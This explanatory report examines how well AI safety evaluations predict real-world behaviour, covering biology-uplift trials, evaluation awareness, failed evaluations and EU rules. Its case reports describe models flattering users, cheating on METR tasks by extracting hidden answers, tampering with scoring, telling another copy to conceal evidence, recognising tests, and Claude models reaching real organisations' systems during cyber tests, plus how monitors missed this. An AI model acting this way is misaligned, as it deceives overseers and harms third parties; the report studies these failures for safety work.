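*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models help beginners do actual laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that represent how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells,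 assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

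After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

### Why the models helped so little

One explanation for the gap is that written tests overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on such tests, so weak models were not the reason for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and they can often recognise a wrong answer that a novice would follow. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed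 at growing cells.

Novices don't draw out all of the models' ability, even on tasks that require no laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices may have used older models, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. A developer that tests only the model doesn't learn how much of its ability users can draw out.

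The other explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to roughly 12%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group.

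The models may also have been too old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task and found that practical skill may have been less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%.

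Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the failure on bad advice and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 may have been unusually capable, so others might still have failed with better advice. The original trial also gave reason to doubt that more accurate advice from newer models leads to more successes in the laboratory, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

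The participants were also unlike some of the people developers worry about. They worked 20 hours a week and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could work full time or already have some training. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to equip a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, while Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and never asked anyone to combine the tasks.

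These explanations are compatible, and the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show whether a low score means a model is safe, the most important question for an inability argument, because all the models had high scores. Testing whether scores predict practical help would require giving different groups models with different scores and seeing whether success rises with the score.

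Simulated tests can also understate what a model can do. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. All three real experiments worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers had shown the model its programming errors until the instructions ran, but they did not do this in the simulated test. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

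The AI Security Institute has reported larger effects than Hong and colleagues found. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also said novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. The first result concerns a written plan, and we can't tell from the second how many of those novices would have succeeded without the model.

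No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials about every six months to validate written tests, and developing new designs to measure how much models help experts. Until someone repeats the trial, a developer releasing a 2026 model can't treat the 2025 result as evidence that its own model gives novices little help.

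### Predicting misbehaviour from real conversations

Ordinary misbehaviour is common enough that developers can check their predictions of it against what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader checked the model's real replies.

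Williams and colleagues compared this method with "Challenging Prompts", a set of conversations that had provoked bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI reports results on that set in its system cards. The comparison used cases where the real rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. For the categories that both methods covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Difficult prompts can still reveal weaknesses, but a better score on them was poor evidence that users would see less misbehaviour.

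The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and failed afterwards. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation software and the real product. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

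Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can also hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both times, the prediction will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of replies from each stage.

The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime may be more likely than other users to choose a temporary chat. The method also gives little information about very rare failures. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

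Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. This version is weaker, but outside evaluators could use it as a rough check on a developer's forecast without seeing private conversations.

### When a model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real users. This assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

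Test results can understate or overstate a model's risk. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer therefore can't assume that a worrying result overstates the risk or that a reassuring one understates it.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also used AI monitors to search the original model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was being evaluated, and for signs that it was considering how others would oversee it.

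| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being evaluated | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about its oversight | 61.9–76.0% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Realistic material therefore removes much of the problem, at least for chat. Realistic tests are harder to make for agents that use files and online services, because the tests have to reproduce those too.

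A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and may not change its behaviour even if it does. The 98.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how many results are wrong, but it does mean that evaluators can't rule out the problem by saying the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

Developers now measure models' awareness of being tested but have no agreed way to adjust evaluation results for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model says it is being tested in safety evaluations and in real use, and treats a high rate in the evaluations as a sign that they may be unrealistic. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test conversations with records of AI Security Institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

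According to Kumari, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Anthropic has based some tests on real internal conversations to make them more realistic. It also plans to keep arguments for safety that do not depend on behaviour in tests, such as evidence from monitoring models in use. Kumari gives no figure for how far Anthropic discounts its test results.

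A developer could at least publish the failure rate for conversations in which the model does not mention being tested. Suppose a model fails in 20 of 1,000 test conversations and mentions being tested in 250. If all 20 failures are among the other 750, the failure rate there is 2.7%, compared with 2% overall. The developer should report both rates and base its decision on the higher one. Even 2.7% may be too low, because the model may have recognised the test in some of the 750 without mentioning it.

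### Why there are so few outcomes for catastrophic harms

No AI-enabled biological attack had happened by February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, but that is weak evidence that models are safe. If serious biological attacks would happen on average once every 50 years without AI, and AI doubled that rate, the chance of seeing no attack in three years would fall only from about 94% to 89%.

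Release gates also remove some of the evidence, because a developer that withholds every model scoring above a threshold never finds out what would have happened if it had released them. Similarly, banks can't observe whether the loan applicants they turn down would have repaid. A bank can lend small sums to a few of these applicants to find out, but a developer can't responsibly release a dangerous model as an experiment.

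### Outcomes that developers can measure instead

Developers can measure the steps that lead to a harm. Many participants made partial progress, so Hong and colleagues learned more from the 22 steps than from the nine people who finished. Researchers can use the same approach for other threats. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges.

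Some new written tests are also closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of real results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts the results of 21 experiments that scientists had carried out but not made public. The model can't have memorised the answers, and its predictions are checked against what happened in the experiments. But 21 experiments is a small sample, and predicting an experiment's result isn't the same as helping someone perform it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work, likewise cautions that it does not measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

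Expert forecasts are another substitute, if someone scores them later. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the novice trial before they were known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI models |
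|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Developers often ask such specialists to decide what score would be dangerous. Developers should also ask them for predictions that a later trial can check, and record how accurate those predictions were.

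After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, but they expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat. A developer can use these outbreak estimates to decide before a trial which result would justify stronger safeguards, although nobody can verify the estimates the way the trial verified the laboratory forecasts.

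Monitoring after release can test a developer's predictions if the developer commits in advance to a threshold that will reopen the release decision. For example, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. Suppose it had promised a review if it found 10 or more cases in a sample of 100,000 replies. If the forecast had been accurate, chance would have triggered a review in about one of every 100,000 such samples. At the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a review would have been almost certain.

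The commitment should name the person who will run the review, the deadline, and the restrictions that apply in the meantime. Without those details, a developer could explain away a bad result while people keep using the model. Other events should also trigger a review, such as a new laboratory trial that finds a large effect, or a new method that makes the model score much higher on a dangerous-capability test.

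For catastrophic harms, the trigger has to be something that happens before the harm, such as a rise in successful attempts to get past the biology safeguards. Developers can't monitor how people use a model that they download and run on their own computers, and can't withdraw it, so the evidence before such a release has to be stronger.

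## Case reports: evaluations that failed and how they were repaired

When something goes wrong with an evaluation, a developer may have to repair the model, the test or both. If a sound test finds that a model gives dangerous advice, the developer must change the model or its safeguards and test again. If the test is defective, the developer must fix or replace it and reconsider the decisions that relied on it. A developer that mistakes one problem for the other could retrain a good model to pass a defective test, or dismiss a real danger as a testing error.

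### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

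Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the good scores against its testers' unease, and it released the update.

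The trial with users was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each beneficial on its own in testing, had together caused the sycophancy. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial measured the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. Developers should judge an update by at least one measure that they did not use to train it.

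OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring how people used the update. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Under its new release rules, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the process and, for some updates, an earlier trial with volunteers.

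Restoring the old version removed the update quickly but did not correct the training that caused the problem. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders couldn't tell how much better the restored one was. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

The new rule may also be hard to apply, because testers will often find something slightly odd about a new model. One solution is to turn these impressions into tests. A tester who thinks a model agrees too readily could write 50 conversations in which the user proposes a bad plan, and OpenAI could compare the old and new versions on them before deciding whether to release the new one.

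### Two defective coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are capability benchmarks that measure whether a model can program. They do not test safety, but OpenAI says that such results inform its release and safety decisions. Each task comes from a real change to a software project. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests determine whether its solution works.

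SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. To make it, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems in 2024, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the test.

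OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems were flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests rejected correct solutions over details that didn't matter, such as not using a function name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests required features the description had left out.

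The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%.

Some answers had leaked to the models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. The strict tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so readers couldn't tell which effect was larger for a given model.

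OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation too, after the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A second review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

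The best model had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. By the engineers' count, no more than 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was a test that an incomplete solution could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 with other faults, perhaps by guessing the missing details or already knowing them. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

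OpenAI did not list the past decisions that had relied on either benchmark. A testing laboratory that found a similar fault would have to assess how the fault affected earlier results.

### Using the same audit on safety tests

Safety evaluators could copy much of this method. OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of each SWE-bench Pro task before using the automated analysis, which made them less likely to repeat its mistakes. For a biology test, experts could check whether each question a model failed was answerable and had a correct answer key. If many questions were faulty, a low score might be a false pass.

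Developers that audit a refusal test have to check the answers that passed as well as those that failed, because checking only the failures will nearly always improve the score. Suppose a grader marks 40 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and the developer's staff find that 15 of them were harmless. The developer could then lower the reported rate from 4% to 2.5%. But if 2% of the 960 answers that passed were harmful, that would add about 19 harmful answers and bring the true rate to about 4.4%.

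OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro has a similar gap. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that a filter had flagged, so they could not count the faults it had missed. They could have checked a random 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks. If all 100 had been sound, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the 445 were broken.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

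The model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
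|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The usual rule, counting cheating as failure, avoids giving a model credit for work it didn't do, but it may also hide ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The rule is therefore cautious when used to show that a model is capable, but lenient when used to show that it is not. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

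If a release gate required extra safeguards at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the first rule and failed under the other two. When the decision depends on the choice of rule, the developer should treat the result as inconclusive.

METR used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. A more direct repair would be to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the tasks on which the model had cheated, but METR's report included no such retest.

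### Test environments with an open internet connection

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in this review, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in a capability test.

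Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. Its search of 141,006 test runs missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and reported no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued their task recklessly. It also said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. If Anthropic had ended its investigation in July, it might have repaired the test environments but not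 the fault in the models.

The changes listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, mostly concern the test environments. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow these practices:

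- Block internet access by default and verify the settings before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- State which systems and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
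- Monitor every run as it happens and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic resumed the outside evaluations under these rules. The rules wouldn't cover every problem, because some tests need internet access. The AI Security Institute had deliberately provided that access in a separate test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so the company added tests based on the incidents. In 150 simulated runs of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using these rates to predict behaviour on real systems.

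Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new blocking monitor reliably caught them, but this is limited evidence because Anthropic built it after studying the same kind of failure. An older monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

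### Why training on the failed items proves little

After a model fails a safety test, the easiest repair is to train it on the requests it handled badly. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 requests, and the developer trains it to refuse those 50. Its score on the same test could rise from 95% to 100%. But if the model has only learned to recognise those 50 requests, it will still fail about 50 of 1,000 new requests.

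An unchanged model may appear to improve when it is retested only on the requests it failed. If every request had an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, luck would determine which 50 requests failed the first time, and running those 50 again would produce only about two or three harmful answers. The developer might think that it had fixed 95% of the problem.

The retest therefore needs new requests that cover the same kinds of harm, written by people who did not help with the repair. It also needs harmless requests, in case the model has just learned to refuse more. For some failures, the developer has to test other abilities too. When Claude developed methods for correcting misbehaviour in an experiment, Anthropic measured a limited set of capabilities and rejected methods that damaged them, but acknowledged that the accepted methods might have damaged capabilities it did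 not measure. It also did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks.

Repeated retests also make it more likely that a model passes by chance. Suppose a developer can release a model if it gives no more than four harmful answers to 1,000 new requests. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 3% chance of passing. If the developer makes ten ineffective repairs and tests each with a new set of requests, the chance of passing at least once is about 25%. The developer should report every attempt, and a pass after many failures should be confirmed by a second test.

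Training can also teach a model to hide misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer problems, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A retest for deception or cheating therefore needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of how the model behaves in internal use.

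Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic concluded that extensive cheating in training can make a model willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. A developer should check that a failed test is sound before using it for training.

### What a remediation record should contain

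Each of these cases left some questions unanswered. A remediation record in the validation file would require the developer to answer them.

| Entry | What the developer should record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The fault, how people found it, and how certain they are of the explanation | Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks |
| Affected results and decisions | Every score and release that relied on the faulty test or model | OpenAI did not trace the effects of its faulty coding benchmarks |
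| Repair | The exact change to the model, safeguards or test | Restoring the old GPT-4o did not correct the training |
| Fresh retest | Results on items not used for the repair, including all failed attempts | SWE-bench Verified's recommended replacement was also defective |
| Subgroup recheck | New results for every language and group on the original list | The larger Qwen3Guard filter was better overall but no better in Hindi |
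| Person accountable | Who must complete the repair, and by when | Several companies or teams may share responsibility for one test |
| Independent closure | Who outside the repair team accepted the evidence, and why | Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings |
| Suspension rule | The restrictions that apply meanwhile and who can lift them | People may keep using a model whose test has failed |

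In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as impossible tasks, and required a new certification for each one it repaired. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The person who signs off on a repair therefore needs to have access to the evidence and no stake in finishing quickly.

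An outside reviewer may also reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, but does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

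The suspension rule should depend on the direction of the error. If a fault could only have made a model look more dangerous than it is, the developer can keep its safeguards in place while it repairs the test. If the fault could have produced a false pass, the developer should restore the safeguards it omitted because of the test, or return users to an earlier version. It should lift those restrictions only after the retest and independent closure.

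The developer should set the retest and the required result before it starts the repair, as in a change control plan for a medical device. A model held back before release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, is already suspended, so the record would mainly need to specify what evidence could end the suspension.

### Failures that nobody reports

Published cases are a selected sample, because someone has to look for a failure, recognise it and decide to disclose it. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. The office also pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for even longer.

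Most of these cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have more failures than their competitors or may search harder and publish more, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often evaluations fail or to compare companies. An organization that has found nothing should describe how it searched. METR, for example, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

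The developers also wrote most of these accounts and chose which details to include. Their explanations of the causes are often plausible but rarely tested. For example, OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up training from the GPT-4o update, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy that training caused.

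## Laws and codes: what they require and how they are enforced

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now give developers less choice about what to disclose. Some of the new laws require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, while others require its tests to meet an outside standard. Only the second kind addresses validity directly, because a developer's own policy may rely on a poor test.

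### The European standard for a valid test

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The article does not specify a protocol or define what makes a result valid.

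The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU AI Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

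Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are three of the four requirements that Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024. For internal validity, results must be "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". A developer might demonstrate this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, measures of agreement between human annotators, and precautions that keep test questions out of the training data. For external validity, results must be "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. To show this, a developer could document how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world.

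These methods are examples, so a developer can choose among them. A regulator can see what could go wrong from a list of differences between the test and real use, but the list doesn't show that the score predicts anything. The Code also doesn't mention construct validity. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same safety label often rank models differently, and a developer could run any of those tests carefully enough to claim internal validity. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could still object that the test is a poor guide to real behaviour.

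The rules on elicitation are more specific. Developers must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Their elicitation methods must at least match the abilities of attackers in the relevant scenario and the tools that users will probably have. A developer that used only simple prompts would have trouble showing that it met this standard if likely attackers could train the model further. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared company practice with these terms. It noted reports of cyber tests with flexible computing limits and weapons-risk tests with results over five attempts.

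Evaluators also need enough time and staff. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Only 17 business days passed between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and its final cyber classification, although testing had begun earlier. The budget has to cover engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. Their work would address the false pass in which a grader records a refusal as a lack of knowledge.

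For each of the main risks, the Code requires the developer to define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to justify how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, and errors like this should widen the margin. The Code lets the developer decide how large the margin is.

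### Results by group, and repairs

The safety chapter does not require developers to report results by language, dialect or group of people. It mentions discriminatory bias only in a list of possible sources of risk, and it includes surveys of vulnerable groups as one optional way to gather background information.

The elicitation rule may partly fill this gap for misuse. Attackers can choose the language, so a developer that tests its safeguards only in English has not matched what they can do. The rule does much less for a Yoruba speaker who asks a chatbot for help in a crisis. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Public mental health is only on a longer list of risks to consider.

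If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. The Code doesn't explicitly require new test items for the second assessment. However, its definition of internal validity lists keeping test data out of training as one method, so regulators have a reason to object if a developer trains a model on the requests it failed and then repeats the same test. The Code doesn't require anyone outside the team that made the fixes to accept the result.

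### The "similarly safe" exemption

Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. One exempts a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. That developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second covers a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model, separately for each risk, and has to satisfy three conditions:

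- It foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, and has no other reasonable grounds, to think that the risk has materially increased.

The exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but it does not require that outsiders ever tested the reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published, if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. It can also be a later model that has completed the full internal process and whose report has reached the AI Office.

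Small increases could also add up. Suppose a developer treats a gain of one percentage point on a benchmark as minor and uses each new model as the reference for the next. After ten releases, its newest model could score ten points higher than the last one outsiders tested. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in these comparisons, and the developer has to justify the exemption to the AI Office. A regulator could keep the increases from adding up by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one outsiders tested.

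### What developers file

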